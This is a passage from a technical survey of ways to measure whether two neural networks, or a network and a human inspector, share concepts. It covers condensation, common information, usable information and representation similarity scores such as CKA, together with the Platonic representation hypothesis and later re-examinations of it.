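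According to Eisenstat, the latents of two almost perfect condensations should correspond one to one if both condensations are *well separated*. A condensation is well separated if, for any two of its latents, at least one has more than k observables in its scope that are not in the other's, unless each contributes to only one observable. If neither condensation is well separated, each latent should still be, to a good approximation, a function of a small group of latents in the other model. Eisenstat has described these results informally but has not published full proofs.

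He also gives cases that the definition handles poorly. The colours of many pixels close together reveal less about a large shape than those of the same number spread across it, so counting pixels is a poor way to measure how much they reveal. One could instead require every point of the shape to lie near an observed pixel, but this doesn't solve every problem.

A tree and one of its branches, for example, may not be well separated. The latent for the tree's overall shape affects all of the tree's pixels, while the latent for the branch affects only some of them. To keep the two concepts apart, we must be able to infer the overall shape from pixels outside the branch. If the branch makes up much of the tree, those pixels may not be enough. The theory works best when concepts differ greatly in scale, but many everyday objects have important parts at every scale.

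A random walk, which goes up or down by 1 at each step, raises another difficulty. One agent might describe a walk of 1,000 steps by its position after 500 steps, then its positions halfway through each half, and so on. Another might begin with the position after 400 steps. Both hierarchies satisfy the independence condition exactly, because the walk's future is independent of its past given its current position. But the position after 400 steps leaves the position after 500 uncertain by about 10 in either direction. The second agent needs several latents to determine one of the first agent's, so the concepts don't match one to one. Eisenstat hopes a broader theory will cover such cases, where each latent corresponds to a few of the other agent's.

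### Translating to and from natural latents

Gillen and Chiang show how to convert each kind of model into the other. Suppose first that we have a condensation whose score is within ε bits of its minimum for every set. Then the collection of all latents that contribute to more than one observable is a mediator to within ε. It meets only a weak form of redundancy, since we may need all the observables except one to recover it. In the factory example, the collection consists of the metal and both stamps, and we can recover it from any three photographs but not from only one.

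To obtain an ordinary natural latent for a smaller group of observables, we take only the latents that contribute to every member of the group. Each observable in the group determines this combination to within ε. The combination is also a good mediator if it contains almost everything that any two or more members share. This condition always holds for two observables, so a single good condensation provides a natural latent for every pair. It fails for the photographs of parts 1, 2 and 3, because the combination contains only the metal and omits the stamp shared by parts 1 and 2.

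Conversely, we can turn a natural latent into a condensation by giving it the broadest scope and storing each observable in its own latent. The mediation and redundancy errors both contribute to the score, so if each is at most ε, the score is within 2ε of its minimum. If we use the true state of the part as the natural latent for the inspector's and the model's verdicts, the score exceeds its minimum by 0.144 bits for a question about either verdict and 0.045 bits for a question about both.

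The exact uniqueness of natural latents follows from Theorem 5.15. Given two natural latents, we place each at the top of its own condensation. Nothing lies above either one, so each must be a function of the other.

Condensation also inherits a weakness through this connection, because its guarantee requires both agents to assign the same probabilities. If the two agents who disagreed about the cable converted their natural latents into condensations, the condensations would differ just as badly.

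### From the theory to trained networks

Like the theory of natural latents, condensation ignores how much computation is needed, as Demski points out. He also finds the retrieval rule artificial. A real agent could use what it has already read to decide which notebook to fetch next, instead of fetching everything with a matching tag. But if it could do this without penalty, it would do best to store a separate compressed answer to every question, and the shared concepts would disappear. Demski suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval, but nobody has developed that version into a comparable theory.

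Fixed scopes are another limitation for an overseer who works with images. In the probabilistic theory, each latent contributes to a set of observables fixed in advance, but a crack can appear anywhere in a photograph. An algorithmic version avoids this by describing one data set with a program and a list of strings, and measuring their length. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives the example of two red squares on a black background. Ideally, one string describes what a red square is, two more describe the individual squares, another gives the background colour, and a top string specifies how to combine them. The "red square" string then contributes to the pixels of both squares, wherever they are.

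This version has trouble with small amounts of information. If 70% of the bits in a random sequence are 1s, each bit has an entropy of only 0.881 bits, but storing it separately takes a whole bit. Representing the 70% figure therefore doesn't help the program unless it groups bits together, and then answering a question about a single bit requires reading more. Eisenstat proposes letting the top string assign probabilities to the other strings and measuring each string by its probability instead of its length.

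Demski suggests two uses for condensation in interpreting neural networks. Researchers could treat a trained network's activations as the observables and look for latents that condense them, or they could design new networks whose structure resembles a condensation. The theory provides no procedure for finding a good condensation, and the number of possible scopes grows exponentially with the number of observables, reaching about 69 billion for the 36 points in the clustering example.

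The first attempt to compute the score for a trained language model apparently came in April 2026. It used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and treated the words of short texts as the observables. Three methods extracted yes-or-no features from the network's activations: a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation by a few directions from a large learned set; principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation; and randomly chosen directions. Each feature's scope was the set of word positions it correlated with.

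On the openings of children's stories, the sparse autoencoder scored best and random directions scored worst. The order changed on an artificial task in which GPT-2 had to recognize which of 50 words had appeared earlier. The sparse autoencoder's best features each detected a single word, and a feature active 2% of the time carries at most 0.141 bits. The principal components split the words into larger groups, and a feature active 20% of the time can carry 0.722 bits. On random passages from the web, no method improved on storing the words separately by more than about 0.1 bits. These results compare ways of extracting features from one network, so they do not test Eisenstat's theorems. Testing them would require comparing two good condensations, such as those of two networks or of a network and a person.

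## Why exact criteria fail on neural networks, and how they are relaxed

The exact criteria require that both parties can compute the same variable with certainty. For neural networks, whether this holds depends mostly on details unrelated to concepts. Two deterministic networks usually count as sharing everything, but a little noise is enough to make them count as sharing nothing.

### Everything or nothing

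Suppose the factory runs two image networks on the same 50,000 photographs and takes the activations of one layer in each network as the views X and Y. The networks are deterministic, so a given photograph always produces the same activations. No two photographs are identical, and in almost any wide layer their activations also differ, if only in a late decimal place. Each set of activations in X therefore occurs with exactly one in Y. In the graph that defines the common part, every photograph is a separate component, and the Gács–Körner common information is:

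K(X;Y) = log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits

This is the highest value possible for 50,000 photographs. Karakasis and Saad note that K equals the full entropy of either view whenever each view determines the other. Mutual information and Wyner's common information are also 15.6 bits, so the photograph's identity is an exact natural latent. An untrained network with random weights also gives different photographs different activations, so it shares 15.6 bits with a trained one. With 100,000 photographs, the figure would rise to 16.6 bits, whatever the networks had learned.

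The exact test also fails for comparisons between a network and the inspector. Suppose the inspector calls half of the photographed parts cracked. No two photographs have the same activations, so a lookup table from activations to verdicts reproduces all 50,000 verdicts. This makes the inspector's verdict a function of the network's representation, and K is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no verdict. An untrained network also gives every photograph different activations, so it too passes the test for having the inspector's concept of a crack.

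Adding a little Gaussian noise to one network's activations lets every set of activations occur with every photograph, because the noise can take any value, however improbable. The graph is then in one piece, so the common information K is 0, even between a network and a noisy copy of itself.

Rounding can cause the same collapse without any randomness. Suppose the two networks assign codes to photographs in unrelated, effectively random ways. If rounding leaves each network with a million possible codes, most photographs still have a code of their own in both networks, and K is about 15.5 bits. If coarser rounding leaves only 1,000 codes per network, about 50 photographs receive each code. The overlaps then link all the photographs into one component, and K falls to 0, although the networks are equally unrelated in both cases.

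### Mutual information and flexible correlations

In the last example, mutual information is 4.3 bits over the 50,000 photographs rather than zero, but it is no more reliable. The 1,000 codes allow a million pairs, most of which never occur, so knowing one network's code narrows the other's from 1,000 possibilities to about 50.

A similar problem caused a dispute about how networks learn. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that a layer's mutual information with the input rises and then falls during training. They saw this fall as evidence that networks learn to generalize by compressing their inputs. They estimated the information by sorting activations into bins. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) found that the fall depended largely on the activation function. Functions that level off at both ends push many activations into the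 outermost bins. Networks with the common ReLU function, which doesn't level off for large inputs, usually showed no fall but still generalized.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld et al., 2019) explained why the estimates were misleading. In a typical deterministic network, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite if the inputs are continuous and constant if there are finitely many, so it can't fall during training. The binned estimates had tracked how tightly the activations clustered. Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information finite by adding noise inside the network.

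However, the result then depends on the amount of noise. Suppose a neuron's activation follows a Gaussian with variance 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the noisy activation carries 3.3 bits about the original. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, it carries 10 bits. If activations are binned instead, the result depends on the number of bins. For an activation spread evenly between 0 and 1, 10 bins give 3.3 bits and 1,000 bins give 10 bits.

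Canonical correlation analysis avoids estimating information, but it can find spurious agreement once it allows more than weighted sums. Kernel versions from around 2000 and a neural network version from 2013 search for flexible functions of the two views that correlate strongly. When every photograph has its own activations, such functions can map both views to the same arbitrary list of 50,000 numbers, one per photograph, and reach a correlation of 1. Karakasis and Saad warned that the agreement then comes from the functions themselves.

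Testing the functions on new photographs reveals memorization but not every meaningless match. If both layers retain all the information in a photograph, flexible enough functions can recover any property of it from either layer, such as the brightness of the top-left pixel. These functions will agree on new photographs too, but their agreement doesn't show that either network uses that property.

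### Tolerating some disagreement

One way to deal with noise is to accept a shared label that the parties don't always agree on. Salamatian and colleagues look for the most detailed label f(X) that the other party can nearly predict:

max H(f(X)), subject to H(f(X)|g(Y)) ≤ δ

Here g(Y) is a label that the other party computes, and δ is the tolerance in bits. The 2020 version replaces g(Y) with Y, which lets the other party use everything in its view. With δ = 0, both versions reduce to the original definition. In natural-latent terms, the 2020 version is a search for a redundant latent with no error for X and an error of at most δ for Y.

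Under the relaxed definition, the rare link in the table of words and codes no longer removes the common part. If the model outputs code 3 for an open crack once in 1,000 parts, its code leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether a part is cracked, so a tolerance slightly above that restores the full bit.

For the original verdicts, the only label that isn't constant is the verdict itself, and the model's verdict leaves 0.242 bits of uncertainty about it. The inspector and the model therefore share 1 bit if the tolerance δ is at least 0.242 bits, and nothing if it is smaller.

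A tolerance can also admit information that only one party has. Suppose the inspector privately marks 1 part in 100 for a reason that leaves no trace in the model's view. The mark has an entropy of 0.081 bits, so it could count as shared under a tolerance of 0.1 bits.

Finding the best label is difficult even for a table of moderate size, so Salamatian and colleagues propose an approximation:

1. Divide each probability in the table by the square root of its row total times its column total.
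2. Compute the second pair of singular vectors of the resulting matrix, which give every value of X and Y a score.
3. Split the values into two groups at some threshold score, and repeat within each group if more labels are needed.

This finds separate components when they exist and weakly linked components when they don't. It works for a table of four words and four codes, but not for a layer with thousands of neurons, where every set of activations occurs only once. A tolerance also doesn't help with the 15.6 bits, because two deterministic networks have no disagreement to tolerate.

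### Restricting the predictors

The 15.6 bits arise because the definition allows any function, including a lookup table. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, instead count only what a limited class of predictors can extract. Let Y be a network's representation, T the variable to predict, such as the inspector's verdict, and 𝒱 the allowed class. The *usable information* is:

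I_𝒱(Y→T) = H_𝒱(T) − H_𝒱(T|Y)

H_𝒱(T|Y) is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the best predictor in the class gives to the correct answer. H_𝒱(T) is the same average for the best predictor that doesn't see Y. If the class contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

For example, suppose two neurons are each on or off at random, and a part is cracked exactly when one is on and the other is off. The neurons determine the verdict, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear classifier, which adds up weighted activations, can do no better than guess. The usable information is 0 for linear classifiers and 1 bit for a class that includes small neural networks.

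This answers the objection by Jenner and colleagues that information theory ignores how much computation decoding takes. If a network stored the overseer's concept in a form that was practically impossible to unscramble, no feasible predictor could extract it, and the usable information would be close to zero. Usable information can also increase from one layer to the next, which mutual information with the verdict can't do. If the next layer has a neuron that is on when the first two neurons differ, linear classifiers gain the full bit.

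In practice, researchers fit a predictor on some photographs and score it on others, so that memorized verdicts don't count. The score also depends on the predictor's confidence. Suppose half the parts are cracked and the predictor is right about 96% of all parts. If it gives each answer a probability of 96%, it extracts 0.758 bits. If it gives each answer 99.9%, the estimate falls to 0.6 bits, because the score penalizes confident errors more heavily.

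With this repair, the result depends on the class of predictors as well as the network. Predictors that are too weak miss concepts that the network represents in a complicated way, while overly strong ones can work out a concept from raw detail that the network only passes along. Mutlu's comparison of digit networks used linear classifiers, so its finding that both networks contained the same information holds for that class. Usable information also requires the overseer to supply T, whereas the Gács–Körner definition was meant to identify the shared variable without being given it.

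### Learning a common code

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, try to find the shared variable from examples. They prefer the common part to mutual information because irrelevant correlations can make mutual information large. Suppose two sensors record whether a component is cracked, coded as 0 or 1, plus a small amount of noise. If the noise in the two sensors is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9999, it adds about 6 bits to the 1 bit of mutual information that comes from the crack. Kleinman and colleagues argue that the common part would contain only the crack, because each sensor can recover it by rounding. This holds only if the noise is always too small to turn a 0 into a 1. Gaussian noise is occasionally large enough to do so, which makes the exact common part disappear.

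Their formal relaxation lets the shared variable Z be random. Each view determines a probability distribution over Z instead of a single value:

max I(X;Z), subject to p(z|x) = p(z|y) for all x and y that can occur together

For views with finitely many values, the maximum is still K, which is 0 for the inspector and the model. This is because the distribution of Z must be the same throughout each component of the graph, so Z can carry no information beyond the component's label. Any tolerance for noise has to come from the training method, which penalizes violations of the constraint without forbidding them.

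The method builds on the *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns an input into a random code and a decoder reconstructs the input from it. Here each view has its own encoder, which produces a common code and a private one. Training minimizes a sum of four terms:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × (difference between the two common codes) + β_c × (size of the common codes) + β_u × (size of the private codes)

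The difference and the sizes are both KL divergences, with a code's size measured from a fixed Gaussian. In most experiments, λ and β_c are 0.1 and β_u is 10. The loss therefore penalizes the size of private codes 100 times as heavily as that of the common code, so training favors encoders that put anything the views share into the common code. Kleinman and colleagues prove that encoders and decoders with unlimited flexibility would separate shared from private information correctly, but their proof requires β_u to be below 1. The proof also covers the common code only as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that individual numbers in the code correspond to individual concepts.

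The researchers tested the method on pairs of artificial images whose common factors they knew. In one collection, each image shows a coloured object in a room. The two images in a pair have the same object size, shape and viewing angle, but independent colours for the floor, wall and object. In the other, each image shows a flat shape, and the two shapes in a pair have the same form, size and rotation but independent positions. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict each factor from the common code and measured the usable information on new images.

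| Images | Shared factor | True value | Recovered from common code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a room | Size | 3.00 | 2.73 |
| Objects in a room | Shape | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| Objects in a room | Viewing angle | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Flat shapes | Shape | 1.58 | 1.54 |
| Flat shapes | Size | 2.58 | 2.45 |
| Flat shapes | Rotation | 5.32 | 2.88 |

For the objects in a room, the common code contained nearly all of the shared information and no information about the colours, which the private codes captured almost perfectly. For the flat shapes, the common code contained only about half of the information about rotation.

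These results depend on knowing the true factors, because the classifiers need labels to train on. Measuring the size of the common code needs no labels, but for the objects in a room the size was 15.0 bits, although the images shared only 8.9. Kleinman and colleagues acknowledge that this number is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true common information. So an overseer who didn't already know the shared factors would have found the right kind of code, but could not have trusted its size as a measure of how much information the images shared.

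In another experiment, each pair consisted of two handwritten digits of the same class, each rotated by a random angle. The common code captured the class, while the private codes captured the rotation and the thickness of the strokes. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give paired images similar representations, also recovered the class but lost the rotation. In short animated videos, the size of the common code generally shrank as the time between two frames increased. It grew again for the last frame, perhaps because the character often returned to its starting pose.

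The computer drew both images in each pair from shared factors, so the pairs had an exact common part. The experiments show that training can find such a part when one exists, but they don't show what the common code contains when two views match only approximately, as the inspector's and the model's do.

### Learning to send shared information once

Another way to relax the exact criteria uses the Gray–Wyner network, which has one channel to both receivers and a private channel to each. *The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* (Viswanatha, Akyol and Rose, 2014) extends both Wyner's and Gács and Körner's definitions of common information to receivers that may make errors up to a set limit. The paper compares the *transmit rate*, which counts the bits on all three channels once, with the *receive rate*, which counts the shared channel's bits twice because both receivers get them.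 Lowering one rate can raise the other, and the curve of best tradeoffs passes through both kinds of common information.

We can see the conflict in the inspection table even when no errors are allowed. Reaching the lowest transmit rate, 1.242 bits per part, requires putting Wyner's 0.955 bits on the shared channel, which raises the receive rate to at least 2.197 bits. The receive rate can be as low as 2 bits, but only if the shared channel is empty, and then the transmit rate is also 2 bits. How much the inspector and the model "share" therefore depends on which rate we minimize.

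de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, turn this into a training objective for neural networks. If R₀ is the number of bits on the shared channel and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers on the private ones, the system minimizes:

β R₀ + R₁ + R₂ + λ₁ × (error on task 1) + λ₂ × (error on task 2)

Setting β to 1 minimizes the transmit rate, and setting it to 2 minimizes the receive rate. The receivers perform tasks, such as naming a digit or its colour, and need not reproduce the input. Two encoders each propose a version of the shared message. The shared channel carries the proposed values where they match and zeros elsewhere. In the experiments, both encoders see the same input, so the system measures what two tasks need from one image, not what two observers with separate views have in common.

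The first test used two grids of random numbers, with some numbers copied from one grid to the other. The copies were always in the same places, so the common part was the copied numbers, amounting to 1.32 bits per position. Without errors, all three classical measures would equal that value. The trained system's shared channel carried the following amounts.

| Pressure to compress | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
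|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.28 | 2.12 | 2.14 |
| Moderate | 1.62 | 1.39 | 1.29 |
| Strong | 1.09 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

All values are in bits per position. Task errors were similar within each row, yet under strong pressure the shared channel carried eight times as much information with β = 1 as with β = 2. Stronger compression also allows larger errors, so the values should fall from top to bottom. But under weak pressure, the shared channel carried far more information in every setting than the two grids had in common.

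In a second test, one task was to name a handwritten digit and the other was to name its colour. The researchers controlled how closely digits and colours were related.

- When each digit had its own colour, the two answers shared 3.32 bits. The shared channel carried between 9.0 and 15.8 bits.
- When the colours were random, the answers shared nothing, and the shared channel carried less than 0.1 bits.
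- When each digit had its own set of possible colours, the answers shared 1.4 bits. The shared channel carried between 5.1 and 11.0 bits.

The system correctly distinguished sharing from no sharing but greatly overestimated the amount. Even Wyner's common information can't exceed 3.32 bits here, because the digit would be a sufficient latent. De Andrade and colleagues also had to lower β to 0.1, because otherwise the system hardly used the shared channel. This value is below the range from 1 to 2 in which β represents a compromise between the two rates.

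Further networks were trained to redraw the digits from one channel at a time, to show what each channel contained. When digits and colours were partly related, the shared channel seemed to contain the right answer whenever a private channel gave a wrong one.

They also tested two pairs of tasks on photographs. One pair was labelling every pixel of a street scene and estimating its depth, and the other was detecting objects and locating points on the body. Across the three computer vision experiments, including the coloured digits, the system's transmit rate averaged 81.58% lower than that of separate systems with the same task performance. On the street scenes, the most compressed version of the system used 42% fewer bits than the most compressed pair of separate systems and performed slightly better. Accuracy hardly changed with the number of bits in these experiments, so the size of the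 saving depends heavily on which versions one compares. Such a saving is evidence to an overseer that two tasks rely on some of the same information, but it doesn't identify that information.

### Using these methods with a person

Neither Kleinman and colleagues nor de Andrade and colleagues compare a model with a person. People labelled many of the street scenes and photographs, but the labels are only task targets.

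A comparison could use a network's activations as one view and the inspector's responses to the same parts as the other. If the inspector only answers "cracked" or "sound", the verdict is the only candidate for a shared variable, so a learned common code adds little, and it would be simpler to estimate the usable information about the verdict. A common code could be more helpful if the inspector outlined each defect or described it in words, but the method would need many such responses, and they take longer to collect.

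The comparison would still require a tolerance, a class of predictors or a penalty that the theory doesn't supply. Human data can suggest a tolerance. In the study of injection-moulded parts, two rounds of annotation agreed on 92% of video frames. If half the frames had shown a defect and disagreements had gone equally in both directions, one round would have left 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the other. Under a tolerance below 0.40 bits, the two rounds of human annotation wouldn't count as sharing the concept of a defect.

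Choosing the class of predictors is harder because it depends on what the overseer wants to do with the result. An overseer who plans to monitor the network with a linear classifier should measure what linear classifiers can extract. A flexible predictor is more appropriate for checking that the network doesn't retain a piece of information, though failing to extract the information wouldn't prove that it is absent.

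## Similarity scores between representations

Researchers usually compare two neural networks by running them on the same inputs and computing a single similarity score for their representations. This is quicker than applying any of these relaxed criteria, and it needs no labels and little computing. The best-known claim that networks are coming to represent the world in the same way is based on such scores. But a score measures the similarity of entire representations, while an overseer is usually worried about a single concept.

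### How the scores work

Suppose two networks process the same n photographs. X and Y are their tables of activations, with each neuron's column shifted to have mean 0.

The scores based on canonical correlation analysis are averages of the canonical correlations between X and Y, or of their squares. Two variants are designed to make the average less sensitive to noise. *Singular vector CCA* first discards the directions in which the activations vary least. *Projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations.

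*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) starts from relations between photographs. For each network, we take the dot product of every pair of rows, which gives a table of how similar each pair of photographs is to that network. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as two long vectors. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that the linear version can also be written in terms of neurons:

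CKA(X,Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of photographs in each network and correlates the two lists. If three photographs have distances of 2, 4 and 5 in one network and 4, 8 and 10 in the other, the correlation is 1. Some researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead, so that only their order matters.

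The *Procrustes distance* treats each photograph as a point in space. It rotates one network's cloud of points to lie as close as possible to the other's and adds up the squared distances that remain. If we first scale both clouds to a total size of 1, the result ranges from 0 for a perfect fit to 2 for no relation.

The last score, *neighbour overlap*, measures how much the two networks agree on which photographs are most alike. For each photograph, we list its k nearest neighbours in each network and take the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. If k is 10 and the lists have three photographs in common, the overlap for that photograph is 0.3. The score is the average over all photographs.

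Apart from PWCCA, all these scores stay the same if we rotate a representation or scale it uniformly. The main difference between them is whether they change when we stretch a single direction. CKA, RSA, Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap generally do, but the plain CCA averages stay the same under any invertible linear transformation, including this one.

A similarity score can reasonably ignore such stretching, because the next layer can adjust its weights to undo it and leave the network's outputs unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues argue against ignoring it. They prove that a score that ignores all invertible linear transformations is the same for any two representations with at least as many neurons as inputs, provided the activations are not redundant. With 100 parts as inputs and 1,000 neurons, a trained network and an untrained one would get the same score. They also observe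 that training is sensitive to scale, and that networks trained from different random starting points have similar directions of large variance. On this view, how much the activations vary along a direction is part of what the network has learned.

### Two calculations

Suppose a network's activations vary along ten uncorrelated directions with a variance of 1 each and an eleventh with a variance of 0.01. The eleventh is 0.1 for cracked parts and −0.1 for sound ones, half the parts are cracked, and the other ten directions carry no information about cracks. Now delete the eleventh direction and compare the result with the original:

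CKA = 10 / (√10.0001 × √10) = 0.999995

The original representation determines the inspector's verdict exactly, so the two share 1 bit of information. The new representation shares no information with the verdict, so it has lost the concept, but the similarity score between the two representations is still almost perfect.

For the opposite case, take only the ten directions of variance 1 and multiply the activations along one of them by 10, which raises its variance to 100. The covariances between matching directions are now 1 for nine of them and 10 for the last:

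CKA = (9 × 1² + 10²) / (√10 × √(9 × 1² + 100²)) = 109 / 316.4 = 0.345

Dividing by 10 restores the original, so each representation is an invertible function of the other. The two share everything by every exact criterion, and a linear classifier can extract the same information from both.

| Score | Crack direction deleted | One direction stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |
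| Linear CKA | 0.999995 | 0.345 |
| RSA on squared distances | above 0.99999 | 0.345 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect fit) | 0.001 | 0.849 |

The RSA values assume that the ten large directions are Gaussian. CCA handles the stretching correctly but misses the deletion completely, because it averages over the ten dimensions of the smaller representation, all of which still have a perfect match. Neighbour overlap has no such simple formula, but its behaviour can be estimated from the distances. The crack adds at most 0.04 to squared distances that average 20, so deleting it hardly changes which parts are neighbours. After the stretching, a single direction accounts for 92% of the average squared distance, so it largely determines which parts are neighbours.

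*Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of hidden representations that produce identical outputs in the next layer but have a CKA of 2M/(M² + 1). CKA has this value, for example, if two directions have variances M and 1 in one network and 1 and M in the other. When M is 100, CKA is 0.02. The paper proposes bringing both representations into a standard form before comparing them, and proves that this raises the score to 1.

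### Testing the scores

To judge a score, researchers need pairs of representations whose true similarity they know. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) judged scores against differences in what networks can do. A good score should change when a representation loses something useful and stay much the same when nothing important has changed.

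The first comparison used copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random starting point. PWCCA placed the seventh layers of two copies further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. By this score, the random start mattered more than a layer's depth. CKA did much better, and Procrustes distance distinguished layers that were at least four or five layers apart.

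CKA did worst when Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual distance between two copies trained from different random starts. They also tracked how well a linear classifier could tell positive from negative sentences. Its accuracy was 80% on the full representation, compared with 50% for guessing.

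| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The deletion example matters in practice because a real network can lose more than half of its usable advantage over guessing before its CKA falls below the level expected between two training runs. In a larger benchmark, Ding and colleagues checked how closely each score followed differences in performance across many networks and layers. The Procrustes distance, which most recent work had overlooked, did consistently well. On one set of networks, however, no score predicted performance on unfamiliar kinds of data better than chance.

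*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested similarity scores on pairs of unrelated random tables and found that most scores were well above zero, especially for wide tables. For two independent Gaussian tables with d columns and n rows, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). By this formula, two unrelated networks compared on 1,024 photographs would score about 0.5 if each had 1,024 neurons and about 0.8 if each had 4,096. Real activations vary along fewer effective directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. The chance level of neighbour overlap with k neighbours is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 photographs, it is just under 0.01.

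Depth also inflates scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 30 and 40 layers have 1,200 such pairs, so even if all the similarity were due to chance, the best score would be higher than a typical one.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the rows of one table, so that one network's activations for a photograph are paired with the other's activations for a different photograph, and recompute the score. After 200 shuffles, they find the threshold τ that a chance score would exceed only 5% of the time, and rescale:

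calibrated score = max((score − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

If the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 is rescaled to 0.2, while a perfect score remains 1. When the score is the best match over many layers, each shuffle is applied to all layers and the best match is found again, so that the threshold accounts for the higher scores that come from searching.

Shuffling removes chance agreement, but some genuine agreement is also misleading. Suppose two networks represent 1,000 photographs along ten directions of variance 1 each, and the two representations are unrelated. Then one photograph is damaged, which raises its value along one direction in each network by 100. This adds about 10 to the variance of both directions and to the covariance between them, so CKA rises from almost 0 to 10²/(9 + 11²) = 0.77. Calibration would leave most of this score in place, because both networks do represent the damaged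 photograph as unusual, even though their representations are otherwise unrelated.

The choice of inputs matters in ordinary collections too. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image networks became stable at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasizes small distances needed 30,000. Scores that focus on small distances depend more on which images the researchers use. A factory's test batch of 100 parts would be far too small for either measure.

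### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made similarity scores central to a larger question by proposing that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data and objectives they train on. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that large networks recover the reality behind them. Even if they do, people may represent the world differently.

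Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than a few. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists. Training also favours simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world made up of discrete events. Each kind of data, such as images or text, gives every event its own distinct label. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best solution makes the dot product of two observations equal, up to a constant, to their *pointwise mutual information*:

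log₂ [P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information is 2 bits. Relabeling events doesn't change how often they occur together, so a network trained on images and another trained on text learn the same table of dot products. Their CKA is then 1, and one representation is a rotation of the other.

The weak point is the assumption that each observation uniquely identifies its event. A caption such as "cracked housing" fits thousands of photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They expect the information shared by two kinds of data to limit how far their representations can converge.

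*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) turns the argument into a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by predicting one observation's representation from another's. If both kinds of data depict the same world, and the training pairs relate the same states of that world, the two networks learn the same representation up to a rotation. The paper also reports that a text network with 109 million parameters aligned with vision better than language models up to 660 times its size. If networks do converge, how they learn may therefore matter more than their size.

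Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks by neighbour overlap. Networks that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another, while weak ones varied more. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision networks and the matching captions to language models, and compared the neighbours of each image with those of its caption. Language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbour overlap with the vision networks. The highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

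### What survived the re-examination

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language networks and applied their calibration. Before calibration, linear CKA rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation for the Procrustes distance also fell, from 0.89 to 0.39, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

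They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them or the overall layout. They call this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. It refines the Platonic version rather than refuting it, since networks with identical layouts would also place the same inputs near each other.

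But how near the nearest neighbours are depends on the size of the collection. In a set of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may share little with the image beyond its general subject. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, the overlap between a vision network's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million images and captions. Given a photograph of a car, for instance, the vision network might now find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

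Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, which suggests that the drop isn't just due to the difficulty of matching ten items out of millions rather than ten out of a thousand. The agreement between vision and language also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues instead compared the closest 1% of each collection. This is strong evidence that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. It also means that the local agreement behind the Aristotelian hypothesis is rather coarse.

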